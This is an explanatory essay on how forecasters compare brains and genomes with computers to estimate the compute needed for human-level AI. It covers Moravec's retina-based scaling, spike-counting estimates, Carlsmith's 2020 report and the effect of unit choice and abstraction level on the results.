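# How the choice of unit and abstraction level changes biological comparisons for AI

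## What it takes to compare a brain or a genome with a computer

People who forecast artificial intelligence have long compared computers with living things. The human brain already does what a human-level machine would have to do, so measuring it might indicate how much computing such a machine needs. Other forecasters start from the genome, the inherited DNA from which a brain develops, or from evolution, which produced the genome. Each comparison converts a count of something biological, such as the connections between brain cells, into a unit that engineers use for computers. The choice of what to count and how to convert it can change the result by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or by more than twenty.

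### The biological counts

Most comparisons begin with neurons, the brain cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, describes the usual signalling process. A neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites. If these signals push the voltage across its outer membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels along a fibre, the axon, to the synapses, where the neuron meets other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with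 the activity of the two neurons, and these changes contribute to learning and memory.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced that figure to a 2009 study of just four men's brains, a sample so small that it supports only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. The disagreement matters little for forecasting, since 99 billion is only 1.6 times 61 billion. Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates that Carlsmith found give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 1e14 to 1e15 (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) in the whole brain, so the total is uncertain by a factor of ten even before any conversion into computing terms.

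*How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* at 15, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* at 12. Power use matters to some comparisons because spikes use energy, so the available power limits how often neurons can fire.

The genome needs a different unit, the base pair, which is one matched pair of chemical letters across DNA's two strands. The human genome has roughly three billion base pairs. A bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, and each position in the genome has four possible values, so two bits are enough to specify a base pair. A byte is eight bits, or four base pairs. This conversion is exact for storage, but it doesn't show how much of the sequence matters for building a brain.

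### The computing units

Our World in Data (2025) defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Floating-point numbers are stored as some digits and an exponent, much as scientists write large figures. The legal definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* also includes assignments, which give a variable a value. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one go, and some people count this as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts it as two, as chip specifications usually do. FLOP counts are therefore somewhat imprecise even for computers, but a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the biological estimates.

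Two more units, parameters and tokens, are specific to AI models. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US congressional commission, defines parameters as "learned numerical values" that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Forecasters often match a parameter with a synapse, because a synaptic weight also sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark that a language model reads or writes in one step.

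### Stock, rate and total

Comparisons between brains and machines often mix up three kinds of quantity. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, like the bits in a memory. A rate is an amount per second, like FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). A total is a rate added up over some period.

| Kind of quantity | Usual unit | Biological example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
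| Stock | bits, bytes, parameters | synapses in a brain, base pairs in a genome | size of a model or a memory |
| Rate | FLOP/s | spikes arriving at synapses each second | speed of a chip |
| Total | FLOP | brain activity over a lifetime | cost of a training run |

Multiplying a chip's rated speed by its running time gives the maximum total FLOP. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the example of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, which can perform at most 3.56e18 FLOP in an hour. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of rated speed, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* also multiplies by a utilisation factor. Its example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s, 86,400 seconds a day and 30 percent utilisation, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP.

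"FLOPs" with a small s usually means a number of operations, while "FLOPS" with a capital S means operations per second, and the two are often confused. A petaflop-day is the total number of operations a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or about 1e20 FLOP.

The same number can also describe two different kinds of quantity. The brain may have 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The match between these figures is meaningless because it depends on the unit of time. Expressed per minute, the rate would be 6e16 FLOP, while the number of synapses would not change. Neither figure is a total amount of computation. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain's first thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds, would come to about 1e24 FLOP.

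A computer can have plenty of one resource and too little of another. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all its synaptic weights. The computer had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step instead, which took extra operations. An estimate in FLOP/s alone would not show the memory shortage, and Carlsmith's own estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate.

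### Training and running

Training sets a model's parameters and is done once, while running the finished model, called inference, takes computation at every use. The two amounts can differ enormously. The original transformer, for example, is a 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow. By Epoch AI's count, running it takes about 3.1e8 FLOP per token, or roughly two operations for each connection. Training it used about 7.5 billion tokens, including repeats. Each token took three times as much computation as in ordinary use, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as producing the output. The total was about 7e18 FLOP, enough to run the finished model on about 22 billion tokens. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, Carlsmith gives about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and 1e19 FLOP to train, a ratio of a billion.

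An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is therefore most directly relevant to how much compute a comparable machine needs to run. The brain's equivalent of training is much less clear. A brain changes its synaptic weights while it is in use, so it has no separate training phase, and it starts life with a structure that evolution shaped. Epoch AI, summarizing a 2020 forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, identifies two main ambiguities in the idea of "training" a brain: how long the training lasted, and how much computation took place at each point. The training period could be one childhood or the whole history of animals with neurons.

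### From a count to a date

Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a short notice of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, gives the argument in its simplest form. A $1,000 computer at the time had enough power to emulate an insect's brain. A machine about a billion times more powerful would equal a human brain, and if the trend at the time continued, it would cost $1,000 in about 20 years.

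Forecasts of this type follow the same steps. The forecaster counts something in biology and multiplies it by a conversion factor, an assumed exchange rate such as so many FLOP per spike, to get a computing requirement. Comparing the requirement with the computing available today gives a gap, and a hardware trend turns the gap into a number of years:

requirement = biological count × conversion factor

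years to wait = log10(requirement ÷ computing available now) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

Here log10 gives the number of orders of magnitude, so log10 of 1,000 is 3. The yearly growth factor is the number by which available computing multiplies each year.

A basic objection is that a brain-like machine needs more than hardware. Kurzweil accepted this, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software "even more critical". Carlsmith points out that machine learning changes the objection somewhat, because training turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the resources needed for training therefore covers part of the software problem, but it still has to assume that a given amount of training on some known kind of model would produce the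 abilities in question.

Estimates of how much computation it takes to model a brain depend partly on what is counted and on the level of abstraction. Counting only spikes at synapses leaves out other ways brain cells affect each other, including chemicals that diffuse through whole groups of neurons, direct electrical links between cells, and possibly signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The level of abstraction is how much detail the model includes. A model can represent a synapse as one adjustable number or as many interacting molecules, and the more detailed version has far more parts to count and more events per second to compute.

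The exchange rate between brain activity and computer operations is the least constrained choice, because brains have no rated speed. The older estimates that Carlsmith reviewed differ on whether to count one spike through a synapse as a calculation, a number of bits, or an operation peculiar to brains. Some authors doubt that any such figure means much. Giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s is "at worst a mismeasurement", according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* quotes a figure of at least 1e17 FLOP/s "according to one definition", but cautions against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

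Carlsmith answers this by asking a narrower question. Suppose that a town wants to build a brick bridge and the only bridge nearby is made of steel. How many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge depends on what one wants to know, but one can still ask how many bricks would be enough to do the same job. Similarly, an estimate in FLOP/s need not imply that neurons perform arithmetic, only that a computer with that much arithmetic could perform the same tasks as the brain. The answer seems sound, but an amount that is enough may be far more than the minimum, so a forecast that treats it as the threshold for human-level AI could put the date too late.

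How much any of these choices matters for a date depends on how fast computing grows. A requirement that is ten times higher adds exactly 1 to the top of the second formula, so the delay is

years per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

If computing doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. The base-10 logarithm of 1.41 is about 0.15, so growing by an order of magnitude takes 1 ÷ 0.15, or roughly 6.6 years. If computing grows tenfold a year, it takes one year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* records fivefold yearly growth in training computing for the leading language models, and at that rate an order of magnitude takes about 1.4 years.

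If computing doubles every two years, it takes less than a year and a half to grow by the factor separating the neuron counts above, and 6.6 years to grow by the factor separating the synapse counts. If the choice of abstraction level changes the computing requirement by twenty orders of magnitude, covering that difference takes about 133 years, or 20 years if computing grows tenfold each year.

We can also use the formula to check a forecast. Kurzweil's billionfold gap is nine orders of magnitude, and closing it in 20 years requires average growth of about 2.8 times a year, or a doubling every eight months. With the same estimate of the brain but a doubling every two years, closing it would take 60 years. These figures assume steady growth. If tenfold yearly growth slowed to a doubling every two years with three orders of magnitude still to go, the remaining wait would rise from three years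 to about twenty.

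## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to compare brains with computers without deciding how many FLOP a spike is worth. He chose the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job programmers had already partly reproduced, and worked out how much computing their programs needed. He then multiplied by how many times bigger the brain is than the retina. The answer depends heavily on how size is measured and on how much of the retina's job the programs have to do.

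### From retina to instructions

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes the retina as a thin sheet of about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second.

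Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

1e6 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1e9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction is one basic step of a processor. It isn't always a FLOP, but the difference is minor in an estimate this rough.

The inputs are also approximate. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred". People stop seeing separate frames at about ten a second, but they can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Using the higher rate would multiply the result by five. The next step is much more uncertain.

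### From retina to brain

In 1998 Moravec put the brain's computing power at 1e14 instructions per second by multiplying the retina's 1e9 by 100,000, his figure for the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. His book chapter *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000 and given 1e12, two orders of magnitude lower.

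Moravec preferred volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. According to Carlsmith, Moravec argued that smaller neurons can evolve without changing the total energy and materials required, so a neuron is a poor unit of computing. Anders Sandberg, who has studied how to emulate brains on computers, replied that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared fairly by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

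The volume ratio is uncertain. In 1998, Moravec described the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick. That makes its volume less than 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times larger. Moravec later compared weights instead, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, and got a ratio of 75,000. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose figures Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which reduces the volume ratio to about 4,000. Scaling by that ratio gives about 4e12, which is closer to the neuron-based answer than to Moravec's own.

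| What is compared | Brain ÷ retina | Brain estimate, from 1e9 for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4e12 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The neuron ratio has a range because the higher value leaves out the retina's light-sensitive cells.

Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes a higher level of abstraction, in which efficient programs reproduce the function of a small circuit of about a thousand neurons without modelling each cell.

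Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its specialised chips at 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency. An estimate of 1e13 instructions per second for the brain would fit equally well if Kasparov's efficiency were about 1/3. For general calculation, Moravec put human ability below one instruction per second, an efficiency of less than one part in 1e14. Efficiency varies so much between tasks that almost any estimate of the brain could pass a test of this kind.

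### How the estimate and the dates moved

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec found that computers took several minutes to process each image from a robot's camera. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that, before he used the retina, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. He got about 1e12 operations per second and wrote this up in 1974.

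A version of the argument appears in Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He defined a system's computing power by the number of different states, N, that it could reach in its next step of t seconds:

computing power = log2(N) ÷ t

Here log2(N) is the number of bits needed to specify one of the N states. Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change every millisecond, which gives 4e13 bits per second. He rated the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, at about 8.5e6 bits per second. He therefore put the brain at roughly a million PDP-10s, or about 1e12 instructions per second, since each PDP-10 could execute about a million instructions per second.

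This comparison mixed two abstraction levels. Moravec counted every possible switch in the brain but only the effects of whole instructions in the computer. He noted that if engineers could rewire the computer's roughly 100,000 switching devices for each task, its potential power would be 1e12 bits per second. At that level, the brain's advantage falls from a factor of about a million to a factor of 40.

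The same essay contains an early version of the functional method. Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

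The 1e13 figure comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), and accounts of how he got it differ. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) cites the book for figures of 1e9 for the retina and 1e13 for the brain, so the multiplier was 10,000. In 2004 he remembered scaling by neuron count, but his 1998 neuron figures give a ratio of only 1,000. Carlsmith quotes the book as saying that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average", which is a reason to use a multiplier above the neuron ratio. The multiplier is also exactly midway, in orders of magnitude, between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000, so it looks like a compromise between the two.

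| Date of estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Hardware forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | switching operations | 1e12 | about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| 1988 | retina × 10,000 | 1e13 | a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | retina × 100,000 | 1e14 | a $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

By the end of the 1970s Moravec no longer expected an Apollo-style project, and thought a supercomputer could reach the required power in about 20 years. His hardware forecast was good, since the largest supercomputers in 1998 could do a few million MIPS, or a few times 1e12 instructions per second. But by then his estimate for the brain was a hundred times higher than in 1974.

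Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain tenfold and cut the assumed price of the machine tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. His forecast date hardly moved, because he also found that computing was getting cheaper faster than before. In his data, the computing available for a given price doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. In 2000 he put the gap between personal computers and the brain at a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. Closing that gap takes 20 years at one doubling a year and 40 years at one every two years. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would save 6.6 years at the faster rate and about 13 at the slower one.

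### What the method assumes

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists other functions that neuroscientists have found, including anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling that an expected flash did not appear, adapting to different light levels, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. A program that only detects edges and motion leaves these out, so Moravec's estimate of 1e9 could be too low even for the retina.

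Scaling up also assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. In an essay published by Edge, an online magazine, Moravec wrote that most of the brain remains mysterious but that its neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. In reply to Sandberg, he argued that the retina probably does more computing than average for its size, because vision matters so much for survival. But the retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer connections and fewer feedback loops. If learning and feedback take a lot of computation to reproduce, scaling up from the retina gives too low an estimate. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless fairly sympathetic to this kind of scaling.

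The computing power a program needs also depends on how it is written. In 1978 Moravec noted that his vision routines would need 10 to 100 times as many machines if they ran in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to program in but slower. His method therefore measures the computing power needed by the best program written so far, and a better program would lower the estimate without any change in the brain. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were already powerful enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply preserved in McCarthy's computer files, makes a similar case and adds that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then current in AI.

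### Copying the retina's signals

Trying to predict the exact spikes the retina sends to the brain takes far more computation than reproducing the retina's function. Carlsmith calculated how much computing power two neural networks need to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander cells in 2019. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded activity, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, but most of that computation is in its first layer, which many cells can share. With ten cells sharing it, as in a typical experiment, the network needs about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells, it needs about 1e7, the figure Carlsmith used, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. A two-layer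 network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017 needs about 1e5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds. This is about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell and 1e14 for the retina, if cells share none of the computation.

Moravec estimated 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, so the networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Scaling them up to the whole brain with the ratios in the first table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Most of that range is above the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith found plausible from counting neural activity.

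Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence, partly because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour pictures a second, and it probably does some of the retina's work along the way. The salamander network uses twice as much computing on a much smaller input of 50 by 50 points. But researchers trained both retina networks on a narrow range of images, and neither adapts to changing light, so a full replica of the retina could need more computing. Moravec's target seems better for forecasting when machines will be able to do what people do, since a useful machine need not reproduce the retina's spikes.

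### Visual cortex, speech and translation

By 2020 researchers could compare software with larger parts of the brain, and Carlsmith made a rough estimate from the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s to classify images with roughly human accuracy on a standard test of 1,000 categories. People recognise many more kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures, so in his middle case Carlsmith multiplied this figure by 100, to 1e12 FLOP/s. He then assumed that classification uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain's, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases give 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

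Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2005 with a program that locates the source of a sound. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, did the same in 2019 with deep-learning systems for speech and language.

| Task | Cost of the program, FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (Drexler) | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translation (Drexler) | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
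| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |
| Classifying images (Carlsmith, middle case) | 1e12 | 0.01–0.1% | 1e15–1e16 |

The third column is largely guesswork. Carlsmith calls his own inputs "very made-up" and compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Brain areas do more than one job at a time. In mice, for example, activity in the primary visual cortex also reflects how the animal is moving. The estimate depends heavily on which program is used for comparison. A leading 2020 system for locating several objects in a picture used 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2, enough to raise the estimate by more than two orders of magnitude.

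### The forecast in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. By 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could perform 1e14 FLOP/s, ten times what he had expected from a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. The GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 at $1,999, also reaches about 1e14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its launch price is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although buyers have often paid more and still need the rest of the computer.

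The computing that a language model uses while writing is roughly

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person writes, it needs about 3.7e12 FLOP/s. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only 1e14 FLOP/s at that speed. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the text.

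Running such a model therefore takes about as much computing as Moravec estimated for the brain. Memory is a tighter limit. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so even at one byte per parameter, storing DeepSeek-V3 would take 21 of these cards.

Current models can write complex software, solve research-level mathematical problems and recall far more facts than any person. Progress on physical work has been slower. In 2000 Moravec thought that robots with 5,000 MIPS might be able to do almost any simple chore by about 2010. A graphics card is now about 20,000 times as fast, yet general-purpose robots are still mostly in trials or narrow jobs. This fits his 1991 argument that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which evolution has been refining for hundreds of millions of years. But it also means that a single estimate of the whole brain's computing power is little help in predicting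 when machines will gain any particular ability.

We also cannot work out how much computing the brain's work requires from the computing used to run today's models, because no one knows how to measure what share of that work a model does. If DeepSeek-V3 did a tenth of what a brain does, all of the brain's work would take about 4e13 FLOP/s, and if it did a thousandth, about 4e15 FLOP/s.

Moravec's dates also leave out most of the cost of training. He expected companies to train robot programs on large central computers, which he suggested might be 1,000 times as powerful as the smaller machines that would run copies of them. AI developers now train models on clusters of 100,000 or more chips like the H100. Such a cluster is rated at about 1e20 FLOP/s, a million times Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. A $1,000 computer may be fast enough to run a human-level program years before or after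 anyone can afford to train one.

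## Counting spikes through synapses

Moravec avoided having to decide how much computing a spike is worth. Most other estimates of the brain's computing power depend on that decision. Their authors count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and treat each arrival as a fixed amount of computation:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

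Neuroscientists can measure the first two quantities, at least roughly. The third is a conversion factor that each author has to choose.

### The older estimates

Carlsmith found nine estimates of this kind from 1989 to 2017, ranging from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. The people who made them include the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Kurzweil.

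| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Value of one spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 1e13 | 10 | 1 bit, or 1/64 of an operation | 1e12 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 1e15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 1e15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 operation | 1e16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 1e16 | 10 | 1 operation | 1e16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2e16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 bits, counted as 5 operations | 1e17 |

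Mead's figures don't fit together, since 1e16 synapses receiving ten spikes a second would give 1e17. Bostrom's multiply to 2.5e17, which he rounded down.

Carlsmith attributes the variation mainly to synapse counts and firing rates, which explain most of it in the middle of the table. The lowest figure depends on an unusual conversion, because Freitas treated a spike as a single bit and packed 64 of them into one operation. Between his estimate and Bostrom's, the synapse count accounts for a factor of 50, the firing rate for a factor of 10, and the conversion from spikes to operations for a factor of 320. The conversion accounts for nearly half of the five orders of magnitude between them.

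Several of the results are close to 1e16, but this agreement is weak support for any of them, because all six authors assumed that spikes through synapses are the right thing to count. If that assumption is wrong, all six estimates fail.

### How often neurons fire

The firing rates in the table are mostly too high. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually give averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that ordinary recordings could miss them.

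Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument from energy, which the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. Lennie put the total cost of one spike at 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses about 3.4e21 of these molecules a minute, or 5.7e19 a second. It has up to about 20 billion neurons. If it spent all its energy on spikes, each neuron could average

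5.7e19 ÷ 2.4e9 ÷ 2e10 ≈ 1.2 spikes per second

But the cortex also needs energy for other things, such as keeping neurons at the right voltage between spikes. Lennie's own estimate was 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 with assumptions that all probably understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

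Bostrom's 100 and Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second are therefore not credible as averages for the cortex. At one spike per second, Bostrom's total falls to 2.5e15 and Kurzweil's to 1e14. The argument applies less directly to the rest of the brain, because about 69 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement, and some types of cell there fire much more steadily. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for the whole brain. Some of the experts he consulted preferred rates up to 10, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

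### What a spike is worth

The simplest estimate counts each spike through a synapse as one FLOP, for adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't have to be very precise either. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, and another source puts the useful precision of a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

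His upper figure is 100 FLOP per spike. Channels in a real synapse open and close over several milliseconds, so the voltage changes gradually, and the timing can affect whether inputs add up to a new spike. Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP to reproduce this response. The other 60 allow for further complications, such as the randomness in whether a spike releases any chemicals.

With the usual synapse counts, the range is

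low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

high: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

These figures differ by four orders of magnitude. Two come from the number of operations assigned to each spike, one from the synapse count and one from the firing rate. Better measurements of the brain could narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate, but they would not by themselves settle how many operations a computer needs for each spike. Computing power takes about 27 years to grow by four orders of magnitude if it doubles every two years, or just under six years if it grows fivefold each year, as the computing used in recent training runs has.

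### Why leave out most of the cell

Counting one FLOP per spike ignores nearly all of a neuron's chemistry. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same research, defends this omission by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives and sends the same signals as the cell will therefore do the cell's part of the work, whatever the model leaves out. A set of such models, one for every cell, should perform as well as the brain.

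Under this argument, a model can leave out a neuron's internal detail, but it may still need a lot of compute. Several experts told Carlsmith that a neuron receives and sends so few bits that its behaviour must be fairly simple. He points out that computing a small output from a small input can still take a lot of work. RSA-240, a number used as a challenge for code-breakers, is only about 800 bits long, yet finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second. Nothing suggests that neurons factor large numbers, so the experts may well be right, but nobody has turned their intuition into a figure in FLOP/s.

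Cells also signal without ordinary synapses. Carlsmith thinks these signals matter to what the brain does but probably add little to the total, because most are slower, less precise or less common. Releasing one packet of a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that spreads through groups of cells, can take around 400 spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but one study estimated that each uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

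Direct electrical links between neurons are harder to dismiss because they pass current continuously, so a model may have to update them at every time step, perhaps 1,000 times a second. An ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second needs only one update per second. Unless electrical links are at least 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses, updating them could take more computation than processing all the spikes. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor, which is a weaker reason than a count of the links would be.

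### The cost of learning

A brain that could not learn would fail at many human tasks, so the estimate also has to cover changes in the synapses. Some changes are too rare to add much to it. According to most of the counts Carlsmith cites, adult humans grow no more than a few hundred new neurons a day. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each such event took many operations to calculate, the total would be small next to the 1e13 or more spikes that pass through synapses every second.

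Changes in synaptic weights can happen much faster, and nobody knows what rule they follow. The candidates have very different costs:

| Learning rule | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian: a weight changes with the activity of the two cells it joins | 3–5 FLOP per update |
| Gradient descent, the usual method in AI | about twice the cost of a network that doesn't learn |
| Several linked variables at each synapse, changing at different speeds | perhaps 2–30 times the cost of a single weight |
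| Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error | far higher, and growing faster than the network |

Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed the third rule in 2016. It addresses the problem that a synapse that changes easily also loses stored information easily. None of the experts Carlsmith spoke to argued that the brain uses second-order methods.

From these figures Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for the spike itself. Lennie's energy figures give this some support. More than half the energy used by the cortex goes to ordinary signalling, so if energy use tracks computation, learning should less than double the total. That assumption is shaky, because some processes use very little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the whole method. The neuroscientist Konrad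 Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust ion channels as well as synapses, and the channels are far more numerous.

### How confident Carlsmith is

The budgets for synapses, firing and learning all go up to 1e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not arrive at them independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and then noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times as much would cover many of the complications. Their agreement is therefore not extra evidence for any of them.

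He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 at under 10 percent. The upper figure is based partly on a physical limit to how much computing the brain's energy supply allows. These are personal estimates by a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

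Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it. One reason to go lower is that neurons are noisy and often redundant. A study of local networks with thousands of neurons found that about ten variables could describe most of their joint activity. If a computer could track those variables directly, it might not need to model individual neurons.

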